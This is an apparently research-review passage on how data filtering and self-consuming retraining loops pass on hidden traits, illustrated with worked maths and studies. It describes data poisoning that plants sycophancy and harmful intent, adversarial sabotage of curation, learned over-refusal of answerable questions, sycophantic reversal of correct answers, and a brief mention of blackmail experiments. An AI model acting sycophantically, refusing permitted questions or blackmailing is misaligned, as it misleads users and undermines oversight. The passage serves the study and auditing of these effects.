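Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, nevertheless passed on traits by selection alone. Their method, Logit-Linear Selection, starts with an existing preference dataset. A selector model evaluates each pair of chosen and rejected responses with and without a system prompt that describes a trait. The score measures how much the trait prompt raises the selector's preference for the chosen response:

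score = [log P(chosen | trait) − log P(rejected | trait)] − [log P(chosen) − log P(rejected)],

where P is the probability that the selector assigns to a response, and "trait" means that the trait prompt is present. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student on them without the trait prompt.

One harmless trait in these experiments is answering in Spanish. If the selector normally assigns the chosen response 7.4 times the probability of the rejected one, and 10 times when told to answer in Spanish, the pair's score is log 10 − log 7.4, or about 0.3. Both responses are in English, so the instruction makes both less likely, but it lowers the probability of the rejected one by a larger factor. The dataset contained no Spanish, yet a student trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish.

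In lecture notes with the same title, Syla and Li (2026) explain why this works. Almost every pair has a slight positive or negative correlation with any given trait, whatever the pair's subject. Training moves a model in the combined direction of all its examples, so many weak correlations can add up. Suppose each selected pair pushes a model 0.02 units towards the trait and one unit forwards or backwards at random along another direction. After one pair, the random push is 50 times as large as the push towards the trait. After 25,000 pairs, the pushes towards the trait total 500 units, while the random pushes mostly cancel, typically leaving about 158 units. The researchers also removed examples directly related to the target behaviour, so obvious hints can't explain the result.

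The score is closely related to the log ratio that Christian, Thompson and colleagues treated as a reward when they compared language models. Logit-Linear Selection therefore resembles filtering with a reward model that rewards only the trait.

### Transfer to other models

Hu and colleagues replicated the effect with Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset. Their selector, the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B, scored 740,000 pairs. They kept 25,000, or 3.4%, for each of two traits: sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, and a wish to harm people. They shortened every response to its first 20 tokens for both scoring and training.

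They then trained five student models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. The students were the selector itself, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Rnj-1. The researchers measured sycophancy by how much a student's answers to factual questions changed when the user stated a belief. To measure harmfulness, they had a language model judge answers to open-ended questions.

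Both traits increased in all five students, compared with the same models before training and with versions trained on a random subset of pairs. The comparison with the random subset shows that preference training alone did not cause the increases. The transfer to other models matters in practice because developers often filter data with one model and train another.

### Recovering the trait from the data

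If selected data acts like a hidden prompt, an auditor could search for a prompt that has the same effect. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, does this in three steps:

1. **Learn a prompt made of numbers.** The model's weights stay fixed. An optimiser adjusts a block of vectors in the place of the system prompt until the model fits the dataset as well as possible.
2. **Turn it into words.** The researchers ask the model to repeat its system prompt.
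3. **Search for a better wording.** The model proposes 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best prompts so far. A program tests each candidate on 256 training examples and keeps the four that fit best, usually for 12 rounds.

SALVE recovered prompts from number sequences generated by teacher models with a preference for one animal, and 18 of 20 prompts named the right animal. An earlier method that SALVE builds on did so for 7 of 20, and seven other methods did so for none. SALVE could also name the animal when the student model had not picked up the preference, so a dataset can contain a recoverable trait that one student does not learn.

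One language model read each prompt recovered from the selected preference pairs and predicted five changes in behaviour, and another checked whether any prediction matched the trait. Most students produced at least one highly rated prompt in three runs, while prompts recovered from random subsets scored near zero. Scores varied a lot between runs. For sycophancy, a run with OLMo 3 produced a prompt containing a promise to give only compliments and a digression about carbohydrates, which scored 1.0, while a run with Llama 3.1 produced a line about recommending a film, which scored 0.1.

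SALVE needs only the selected data and a language model, so it could help an auditor who doesn't have the original pool. But the auditor can't tell from a recovered prompt whether the filter introduced a leaning or the pool already had it. Hu and colleagues warn that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most obvious effects. For a collection of moral essays, the recovered prompt might be an instruction to write thoughtfully about ethics, with no mention of a slight preference for independence over family duty. If the developer still has the pool, running SALVE on a random sample from it as well would help separate the filter's effect from the pool's existing leanings.

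### Why an ordinary reward model may have a weaker effect

The selectors in these experiments had explicit instructions to favour a trait, and the score subtracts their ordinary preference between the two responses. A reward model's preference for a trait is unintended, and the other qualities that affect its scores dilute that preference.

The difference could be large. If trait scores follow a bell curve, the top 3.4% average 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. If a reward model's scores correlate at only 0.1 with the trait, keeping the 3.4% it scores highest would raise the trait's average by about 0.22 standard deviations, assuming a linear relationship. Selecting more data could partly compensate, because small effects add up. Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for a reward model's moral leanings.

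### A judge that only ranks responses

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested a set-up closer to rejection sampling. A neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge, another copy of the same model, ranked them by how much more probable they became when it was prompted to love an animal. The researchers trained students either on one sequence from each group of five or, with DPO, on pairs of the highest- and lowest-ranked sequences. The table shows how often a student assigned the target animal a higher probability than a control model did, so 50% means no clear effect.

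| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked sequences only | 66% | 98% | 72% |
| Lowest-ranked sequences only | 28% | 22% | 18% |
| DPO, highest preferred to lowest | 80% | 96% | 44% |
| DPO, lowest preferred to highest | 2% | 4% | 28% |

The experiment in the first row is the closest to an ordinary filter, since it kept 20% of the texts and did not use the rest. The preference moved in the expected direction for all three animals, although the judge wrote none of the sequences. The percentages measure how consistent the shifts were, not their size. DPO produced much larger shifts in probability for cats and lions.

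The effect disappeared under a more realistic form of judging, in which the judge picked the sequence that better reflected its "inner preferences". Students trained on these choices gave the target animal a higher probability than students trained on the reversed choices for only 0%, 12% and 34% of questions. Replacing the judge with a model already trained to prefer the animal improved the results for lions and pandas but not for cats. Neither form of judging exactly matches a reward model, which gives numerical scores rather than verdicts and doesn't compare probabilities with and without a trait prompt.

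### Judges that favour related models

Ordinary selectors have preferences that nobody requested, such as reward models' leanings towards agency or communion words. Another is a preference for text from related models. Preference leakage occurs when a judge gives inflated scores to a student trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. To study this, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained students on each set of answers, and used the same three models to judge the students' answers.

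On one set of 805 questions, GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in 36.8%. To calculate the leakage score, the researchers compare each judge's win rate for its own student with the average of both judges' rates for that student. GPT-4o's rate was 20% above that average and Gemini's was 17% above. The score is the average of these two percentages, which is 18.4% before rounding.

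Averaged over two benchmarks, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% for one type of student and 27.9% for another. It was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' text, but a small classifier identified with 82% accuracy which of the three students had written a response. When the researchers had another model rewrite the responses to remove their style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style probably explains part of the preference.

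Leakage tended to be greater for subjective tasks, such as writing, than for mathematics. A selector of value-laden texts might therefore favour essays from related models for their style, and also bring those models' moral tendencies into the training data. However, the main experiments measured how judges evaluate students and did not test judges as data filters.

### Selectors without a prompted trait

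One of Li, Sun and colleagues' smaller experiments comes closer to filtering. GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between two responses to each question, under instructions to be impartial, and the researchers trained students on those choices with DPO. Leakage was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the models had written the training answers. This suggests that models pass on less through ordinary choices than through writing. The 5.2% score is weak evidence that choices pass on anything, because rewording the evaluation prompt in another test changed one leakage score by 10 points. The result also doesn't show which preference the students learned.

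The training of OLMo 3 is a clearer example of an unintended trait, and it comes from a real training process. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied why the model became more sycophantic. After DPO, it abandoned correct answers 32% of the time when the user objected, up from 12%. In about half of the preference pairs, the chosen response came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small model that was far less sycophantic. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while reversing the labels produced 0.6%.

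For most of the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 had selected responses from a pool of 23 models. Training on these pairs alone produced less than half of the full increase. Blank, Ying and colleagues suggest that the better responses often came from more capable models, which also tend to be more sycophantic. If so, a selector can pass on a trait it doesn't have, because it favours responses from models that do. But in Tülu 3, another open model, sycophancy fell slightly after DPO, even though all its preference pairs came from a GPT judge's choices.

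The cause would be hard to find by reading the data. Only 11 pairs showed a user correcting a fact, and none contained the behaviour the researchers were testing for. Deleting up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had linked to the change had little effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also found little sign of sycophancy in the data. Logit-Linear Selection barely outperformed random selection on the Qwen pairs, probably because the signal was spread across nearly all of them. Training on only the chosen responses produced less than half the increase that came from DPO, which also uses the rejected ones. A filter that keeps texts without contrasting them with rejected ones may therefore transmit such traits less strongly.

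*Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs* used people as the selectors, training separate models on neutral conversations rated by people from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. None of the models reliably moved closer to the opinions of its raters' country. The experiment could easily have missed a weak effect, because it used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters and about 600 pairs per country, compared with 25,000 pairs in Hu and colleagues' replication.

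The strongest evidence that a judge can pass on its own quirks comes from reinforcement learning, which repeatedly scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examined judges that reject some correct answers. One OLMo judge rejected 84% of a Llama student's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day states. After training with this judge, the student refused to answer 89% of the questions about former states but only 5% of those about present-day states, even though it knew the answers. Students trained with random rejections refused about as many questions overall, but their refusals were not concentrated on the questions where the judges were most doubtful.

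The judge changed which answers the student gave without removing the underlying knowledge, and it turned a difference of degree into almost complete refusal on one subject. A reward model that often marks down defences of arranged marriage could similarly produce a model that can explain the practice but refuses to argue for it. However, the experiment covered only factual questions, and reinforcement learning applies the judge's scores throughout training, whereas a data filter usually runs once, before training.

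## The mathematics of repeated filtering

Most of the experiments described so far filter the data once and then train a model on it. In a retraining loop, each model trains partly on the previous model's filtered output, so the filter applies even a small preference again in every round. Since 2024, researchers have proved the long-run results of several simplified versions of this loop.

The later proofs build on a result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024). The paper's motivating example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. Users pick one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. A model trained on JourneyDB therefore learns from another model's output, but only from the pictures users preferred.

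### One round of selection

Write p_t(x) for the probability that the model in round t produces text x, and r(x) for the reward, the score that the selector gives x. Each round has three steps:

1. The model generates K candidates independently of one another.
2. The selector keeps one of them at random, with better odds for higher rewards. The chance of keeping x is exp(r(x)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K candidates. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.
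3. The next model learns the distribution of the kept texts.

To enter the new training set, a text has to turn up among the candidates and then win. It could be in any of the K positions, which gives

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × H(x),

H(x) = the average of K · exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y₁)) + … + exp(r(y_{K−1}))],

where the y's are rival candidates from the same model. Texts with H above 1 become more common, and the rest become rarer.

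Now let K grow. If we divide the top and bottom of the fraction by K, x's own term in the denominator becomes negligible. The rest approaches M_t, the average of exp(r) over everything the model produces. So with many candidates,

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × exp(r(x)) / M_t.

Each round of filtering multiplies a text's probability by exp(reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A small K, the number of candidates compared at a time, slows this down because a text's share can grow by at most a factor of K per round. With two candidates, it can at most double.

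### Fifty rounds with three moral perspectives

After t rounds, the ratio between any two texts is

p_t(x) / p_t(y) = p_0(x) / p_0(y) × exp(t × (r(x) − r(y))).

Differences in reward compound with each round of filtering, while the starting shares enter the calculation only once. Suppose three moral perspectives make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a model's output, and every text from the first gets a reward of 1.0, from the second 0.9 and from the third 0.5. These preferences are mild, since in a direct comparison the selector would choose the first perspective over the second 52.5% of the time and over the third 62% of the time.

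| Rounds | First (reward 1.0) | Second (0.9) | Third (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 29.1% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 84.4% | 15.5% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 96.1% | 3.9% | under 0.001% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 0.3% | under 0.001% |

Rejection sampling, which always keeps the highest-scoring response, would be far quicker. With 10 candidates, the first perspective would be selected whenever at least one of them expressed it, so its share would reach 99.99% after one round.

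Real scores also vary within each tradition, so the average score doesn't determine which tradition remains after many rounds of filtering. A tradition whose essays usually score low could still make up most of the remaining data if it produced the few highest-scoring essays, but only essays like those would survive.

Ferbach and colleagues link repeated filtering to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards high rewards but penalises it for moving away from its starting point. In the many-candidates case, t rounds of selection and retraining produce the same distribution as this kind of reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 1/t. A developer who only filters and retrains is therefore still optimising the reward, even without using reinforcement learning.

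### Why the loop converges

The many-candidates formula makes the outcome easy to see, but Ferbach and colleagues also prove it for any K of at least 2. They make three main assumptions:

- The reward function never changes, and r* is the smallest upper limit on the rewards of the first model's output.
- The first model has some chance of producing texts with rewards as close to r* as one likes.
- Each new model reproduces the distribution of the kept texts exactly, which in practice would take unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

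The proof follows M_t, the average of exp(r), from round to round. It satisfies

M_{t+1} ≥ M_t + ((K − 1) / K) × V_t / exp(r*),

where V_t is the variance of exp(r) across the model's output. The average therefore rises as long as the rewards differ, but it can't rise above exp(r*).

To show that M_t approaches its upper bound, exp(r*), Ferbach and colleagues first prove that the share of texts with nearly maximal rewards never falls. If M_t stayed below exp(r*) by a fixed margin, those texts would keep the variance above a positive constant. M_t would then grow by at least a fixed amount every round and eventually exceed exp(r*), which is impossible. So M_t approaches exp(r*), and the variance approaches zero.

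If the first model can produce texts with the maximum reward, the loop converges on the first model's distribution restricted to those texts. Selection adds nothing that the first model could not already produce. Two perspectives with equal top rewards would keep their original proportions, but if the rewards differed even slightly, the loop would eventually eliminate the perspective with the lower one.

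No real model meets the third assumption, so Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate within ten rounds. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the answer was. The classes' shares of the images still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A reward for clear writing could shift the balance between moral traditions in the same way.

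### What fresh data protects

Suppose that half of each round's training data is fresh and unfiltered, with the original 60–30–10 split. The update becomes

p_{t+1}(x) = ½ p_0(x) + ½ p_t(x) × exp(r(x)) / M_t.

The shares stop changing when p_{t+1} = p_t. Solving for that point gives

p(x) = ½ p_0(x) / (1 − ½ exp(r(x)) / M).

The three shares add up to 1 only if M is about 2.565, so they are 64%, 29% and 7%. The filter still favours the first perspective, but the others persist indefinitely.

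Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that the loop settles at such a point when there are many candidates. For a finite number K of candidates, their guarantee requires more than (K − 1)/K of the data to be fresh, which is half for pairs and 90% for ten candidates. Ferbach and colleagues need the same threshold to prove a limit on how far the model can move from the fresh data. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a loop with less fresh data might also settle.

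Fresh data also makes the outcome less sensitive to errors in the reward. Zhao and colleagues show that without fresh data, a small change in the reward can completely change the final distribution. In the example, raising the second perspective's reward from 0.9 to 1.01 would make it dominate eventually, although it would take about 70 rounds to match the first perspective's share. With half fresh data, the same change moves the shares only to 62%, 31% and 7%. This sensitivity matters because even highly rated reward models often disagree.

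The protection depends on leaving the fresh data unfiltered. In the example, the unfiltered half alone guarantees the third perspective at least 5% of every training set, however low its reward. If the developer pools the fresh and generated texts before filtering, that guarantee disappears. The table shows where the shares settle in each case, and what happens if all the rewards are five times as large.

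| Rewards | Fresh half | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 | Unfiltered | 63.8% | 28.8% | 7.4% |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 | Filtered | 67.6% | 27.6% | 4.7% |
| 5.0, 4.5, 2.5 | Unfiltered | 71.6% | 23.2% | 5.3% |
| 5.0, 4.5, 2.5 | Filtered | 83.2% | 16.3% | 0.5% |

Filtering the fresh data makes a modest difference if the filter is mild, but with a strong filter it cuts the third perspective's remaining share by nine-tenths. A hard threshold that rejects all of that perspective's texts would remove it completely, however much fresh data came in. Developers of pretraining datasets usually filter fresh web pages, so the filtered rows are closer to practice.

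### Filters that check for mistakes

Developers also filter generated data to remove errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with linear regression, in which a model estimates the coefficients that link inputs to an output. A verifier accepts a generated data point if it is close enough to the verifier's own prediction, and the next model is fitted only to the accepted points.

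Yi and colleagues prove that, sampling noise aside, the distance between the model's coefficients and the verifier's shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round. If the number of accepted points keeps growing, the model converges on the verifier's coefficients, which they call the verifier's "knowledge center". A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not the coefficients it converges on.

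The loop can therefore improve a model for a while and then make it worse. Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 10, the verifier's value is 11, and the model's estimate starts at 8. If the gap between the model and the verifier shrinks by 20% per round and we ignore noise, the model's estimate is 10.02 after five rounds. After 20 rounds it is 10.97, and the model has picked up nearly all of the verifier's error.

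Yi and colleagues found a similar dependence on the verifier in an experiment with handwritten digits. They trained a generator on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a verifier scored as most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, quality came close to that of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, quality plateaued early or declined. Even the strong verifier tended to reject the kinds of digits that were hardest to generate.

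With value-laden text, the model would still move towards the verifier's standard, but nobody could tell when improvement had turned into error. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single "true model".

### Selectors that disagree

Zhao and colleagues allow for disagreement between raters by adding independent random variation to each candidate's score. Without fresh data, the loop still collapses onto the texts that score best after averaging over the variation.

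The outcome can be different if a single consistent preference makes each choice. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, draw a reward at random for every selection: r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. With many candidates, the update is

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × [q × exp(r₁(x)) / M₁ + (1 − q) × exp(r₂(x)) / M₂],

where M₁ and M₂ are the current averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). These separate averages protect diversity. When the favourites of r₁ become rare, M₁ falls, and each remaining favourite gets a larger boost. Merging the two rewards into one score before selection would remove this effect.

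Falahati and colleagues prove that both groups of favourites survive if the groups do not overlap, the first model produces some of each, and each reward scores the other's favourites clearly lower than its own. The proof also requires all remaining texts to lose share in every round. As the rewards become more sharply opposed, the share of r₁'s favourites approaches q.

They interpret this limit as a bargain. If the texts r₁ ranks highest have share a, the two sides' gains over losing completely are proportional to a and 1 − a. A weighted Nash bargain, a standard solution in game theory, maximises a^q × (1 − a)^(1 − q), which gives a = q. Whether the bargain is fair depends on who chose q. The conditions require all texts that neither side ranks highest to disappear, including those that express a compromise.

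How strongly must the rewards disagree? Take two perspectives and two rewards, each of which scores its own favourite g points higher. Solving the update for its resting point gives the larger side's favourite a share of

q + (2q − 1) / (exp(g) − 1),

provided that this is below 1. With q = 0.7 and g = 3, the share is 72%. If g is below about 0.85, the smaller side's perspective disappears. At that gap, each reward would pick its own favourite in 70% of direct comparisons. A side that makes 30% of the choices therefore keeps its perspective only if both sides choose their own favourite more than 70% of the time.

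Whether a rare perspective survives also depends on the number of candidates, K. Selection uses that perspective's own reward 30% of the time here, and its share can then grow at most K-fold. To survive, it needs 0.3 × K to be greater than 1, which requires at least four candidates. If the selector only compares pairs, the majority's perspective takes over, however strong the minority's preferences are.

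Falahati and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10. With two equally frequent rewards, the images were as varied as a set of about three equally common classes, and with five, they were as varied as a set of more than five. But when two rewards were split 30–70, the generator produced almost only one class, although the theory for sharply opposed rewards predicts a 30–70 mixture. Too few candidates per choice could explain the difference.

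In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) derived nearly the same equation while studying sabotage. Their second reward is that of malicious users, whom a rival company has recruited to spoil a model. If the malicious reward is positively correlated with the genuine one, the average genuine reward still rises. If the correlation is negative, the average is no longer guaranteed to rise, even when real data is added. Wei and Zhang prove only that the model could get worse in that case, not that it must.

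The mathematics is the same whether conflicting choices come from an attack or a sincere minority view, so a developer who deletes them as sabotage could be removing what keeps a moral tradition in the data.

### Models that train on one another's output

In a single loop with a fixed reward, more selection brings the model closer to what the selector favours. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that more selection can fail to do so when two models train on each other's output. Under fairly strong assumptions about the training losses, the paper proves that the pair settles at a stable point if both models use enough real data. It then calculates how that point moves when one model receives more human-selected data.

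A small example shows how the effect can reverse. Suppose raters value candour, and the texts they select push model A up by 1 unit of candour and 2 units of warmth. Model A also learns from model B, whose output reflects what B learned from A, but in distorted form. Each unit of warmth in A comes back as 0.9 units less candour, and each unit of candour comes back as 0.9 units more warmth. At the stable point,

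candour = 1 − 0.9 × warmth,

warmth = 2 + 0.9 × candour,

which gives a candour of −0.44 and a warmth of 1.60. Selecting for candour has reduced it.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar example with a text model and an image model. With the numbers in that example, the feedback is so strong that repeated retraining would move the pair away from the stable point. Their larger, 24-dimensional simulation is better evidence. When the two models were strongly coupled, giving one model more human-selected data improved its own alignment but worsened the other's.

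With many models, mutual training also reduces the differences between them. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, represent the models as a network in which each link carries generated text from one model to another. Every model has its own source of real data. If all links run equally in both directions and each model fits its training data exactly,

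diversity of outputs ≤ diversity of real data / (1 + λμ)²,

where diversity is the variance between the models' average outputs, λ is the amount of generated data per unit of real data, and μ measures how well connected the network is. If every model draws equally on all of them, μ is 1. With equal amounts of real and generated data, at most a quarter of the original diversity then remains. If the network consists of two groups with few links between them and μ is 0.05, the limit is 91%.

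This model has no filter, so the loss comes from mixing alone. A shared filter would add selection pressure in the same direction everywhere, but the theorem doesn't cover that. The theorem also measures only differences between models, so a single model could still express several views.

### Losses by chance

The theorems about shares assume unlimited data. With a finite sample, a rare view can disappear even if the filter has nothing against it. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, compares this to genetic drift, the random loss of rare genes in a small population. If a form has frequency p, the chance that it is missing from a sample of M is

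(1 − p)^M.

On average, a form's frequency doesn't change from one round to the next. But once its count in the sample reaches zero, a model that learns only from that sample can't bring it back.

Selection makes a perspective rare, and drift can then eliminate it. In the three-perspective example without fresh data, suppose the developer keeps 2,500 texts per round. At the third perspective's share after ten rounds, the sample would contain about two of its texts on average, with a 9% chance of containing none. At its share after 15 rounds, that chance would be 81%. The formulas for unlimited data never reduce a perspective's share to zero, but a real loop would because its samples are finite.

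Riis also studies what happens when people or programs select which generated text to publish. If published text merely reflects what models tend to write, public text converges to a state that short word patterns fully describe. If selection favours quality, correctness or novelty, longer-range structure can survive. Riis proves this for n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. The second result holds only for gradual selection rules, not hard cut-offs.

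Text can have longer-range structure without expressing a range of views. When Riis applied a filter of this general kind to a model of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, the model could use its longest word patterns for more of the text, but its output became more repetitive. Riis notes that in open-ended prose, selection may simply reinforce existing social or editorial preferences.

### Filters that change between rounds

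Nearly all of these theorems hold the selector's reward fixed. The clearest exception is *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which lets users' preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. It represents each text as a list of features and users' taste as a list of weights on those features. After every round, the weights move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

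The best-scoring texts win when the reward is fixed. Wei and colleagues prove that when preferences drift and no fresh data is added, any text can become the permanent winner if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and the users' taste, an outcome they call "winner lock-in".

Suppose perspective A makes up 40% of a model's output and its opposite, B, makes up 60%. Users start with a slight preference for A and would choose it in 52.5% of direct comparisons. If their taste never changed, A would eventually make up nearly all of the output. Now suppose their taste moves halfway towards the model's output after each round. A rises to 42% in the first round, but most of what users see still expresses B, so they come to prefer B. After seven rounds, A makes up about 1% of the output.

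With a large enough share of fresh data, the loop again reaches a single outcome from any starting point. The proof relies on a very cautious estimate of how much one round can magnify a difference between two models. At a moderate setting for how sharply users choose, the estimate is 139-fold, so a guarantee based on it alone would limit filtered data to less than 1% of each training set, though the loop may well settle with much more filtered data than that.

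This theorem describes people who change, but no published theorem appears to cover a reward model or quality classifier that developers retrain on texts the previous version selected. A simple calculation suggests the details of the retraining would matter a great deal. An ideal quality classifier ranks texts by p_ref(x) / p_web(x), the ratio of a text's likelihood in the reference set to its likelihood on the web. Suppose the developer uses each round's selected texts as the next reference set, keeps the original pool as the counterexamples, and uses this ratio in place of exp(r).

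If the first round multiplies p_0 by exp(r), the ratio of the new distribution to p_0 is proportional to exp(r). Applying that ratio to the new model's output gives p_0 × exp(2r) after the second round. The ratio is then proportional to exp(2r), so the third round gives p_0 × exp(4r). The exponent doubles each round, so seven rounds narrow the data as much as 64 rounds with a fixed filter.

If the developer applies the same ratio to the original pool instead of the new model's output, the result is p_0 × (p_t / p_0) = p_t, so the data stop narrowing after the first round. With a hard threshold, the result would no longer be p_t, because the threshold keeps only the texts with the highest ratios.

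## Feedback loops in simulations and in practice

The theorems describe how a filter's influence spreads through one or more models that retrain on generated text. In practice, it can also spread through shared labels, benchmarks and public datasets, and a developer can change or withdraw a filter that others still depend on. The best-documented case is Perspective API, the toxicity-scoring service.

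### Perspective API as labeller, filter and grader

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered Perspective API for free since 2017. The service scores short texts for toxicity from 0 to 1, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Eighteen are critiques, and they sorted the other 223 by use.

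| Use of Perspective API | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing it with other toxicity or hate speech detectors | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering text used to train language models | 29 |

The same Perspective scores could determine both what a model learned from and how safe it later appeared. Researchers turned the scores into training labels, often by marking as toxic every text that scored above a cut-off such as 0.7. They trained models on those labels, then tested the models with Perspective itself or with benchmarks it had labelled. Google and DeepMind also used Perspective to remove text before pretraining.

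Such a test can miss the filter's errors. Suppose a pool contains no harmful text, and 10% of it is in a certain dialect. A classifier wrongly flags 40% of the dialect texts and 10% of the others, so filtering cuts the dialect's share to 6.9%. One model is then trained on the full pool and another on the filtered pool. If each model writes in the dialect as often as its training data did, and the classifier makes errors on their output at the same rates as before, it flags 13% of the first model's output and about 12% of the second's. The filter seems to have made the model safer, although neither model wrote anything harmful.

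Perspective has made errors of this kind. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, and later studies found that it flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs too often. It scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation did not mention. Unless a developer split up long pages, an insult quoted at the start of a memoir could cause a filter to remove the whole memoir.

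Hartmann and colleagues argue that the loop amplified such errors, but they base this on qualitative evidence and their literature review. They count each paper under only one use, so their counts don't show how many models were trained on Perspective-filtered text and then tested with Perspective. They also didn't measure how much any error grew.

### Silent retraining and closure

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without numbering the versions or publishing a full list of changes. It had to update the model to keep up with new slurs and coded language, but the updates also changed the meaning of earlier results. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a popular benchmark whose labels came from Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number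 of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks.

A developer who compared a new model's score with an older published score could therefore have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in the model. The same problem affects training filters. Two teams could apply the same threshold to the same web pages in different years and keep different texts, with nothing in their reports to explain the difference.

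Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. After that, outsiders will no longer be able to rescore a text to check an old filtering decision. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets as a partial record and asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave to annotators.

Perspective's concept of toxicity will outlast the service because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, learned from datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Some newer classifiers let developers write their own definition of harm in a prompt, but others can reproduce the results only if the developers record each version of the prompt. Perspective's faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published more about it than most companies publish about their tools. Less open filters may have worse faults that nobody outside the companies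 has been able to document.

### One model's ratings in another model's training data

Language models now influence filters more directly, by rating the examples that the filters learn from. Published reports show that Llama 3 70B's ratings were used to train the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and that developers trained EngGPT2 partly on the pages this classifier selected. To close the loop, someone would have to use EngGPT2, or another model trained on FineWeb-Edu, to rate pages for a later filter. Here that step is conjecture. Even if it happened, the original preference might not grow, because the new model would also have learned from other data and the new rating prompt might set different criteria.

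A language model can also influence what a filter selects without rating any text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* describes a classifier whose examples of good text came partly from a set of about 75,000 conversations between people and GPT-4, and partly from synthetic text that had been used to train a European language model. The researchers used the classifier to select web pages and trained a new one-billion-parameter model on them. Text that resembled an existing assistant's answers therefore had a better chance of entering the new model's training data.

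In the same paper, one filter shaped the next. One variant used a preliminary classifier to score web pages, then trained the final classifier to reject those between the 50th and 75th percentiles, instead of pages drawn at random from the web. These pages were typically fluent but not very useful, and rejecting them improved the trained models in French and Spanish. But if the preliminary classifier had placed most personal testimony in that range, the final one would have learned to treat testimony as bad text.

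A filter's standard can also carry over between languages. A classifier trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic examples ranked French pages much as a French classifier did (correlation 0.88). The researchers can't tell whether the classifiers respond to a shared form of quality or just to similar formatting in the examples. Either way, developers who build separate filters for several languages may apply nearly the same standard in all of them without intending to.

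### Claude's part in training its successors

The second route is data that developers write to teach a model values. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. They say the document plays "a crucial role in our training process" and list "several Claude models" among its authors. Earlier models have therefore contributed to the standard that later ones learn from.

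Anthropic has also documented Claude writing such training data. The blackmail experiments by Kutasov and colleagues contain the main parts of a feedback loop: a model writes value-laden text, models judge it, and a model learns from what remains.

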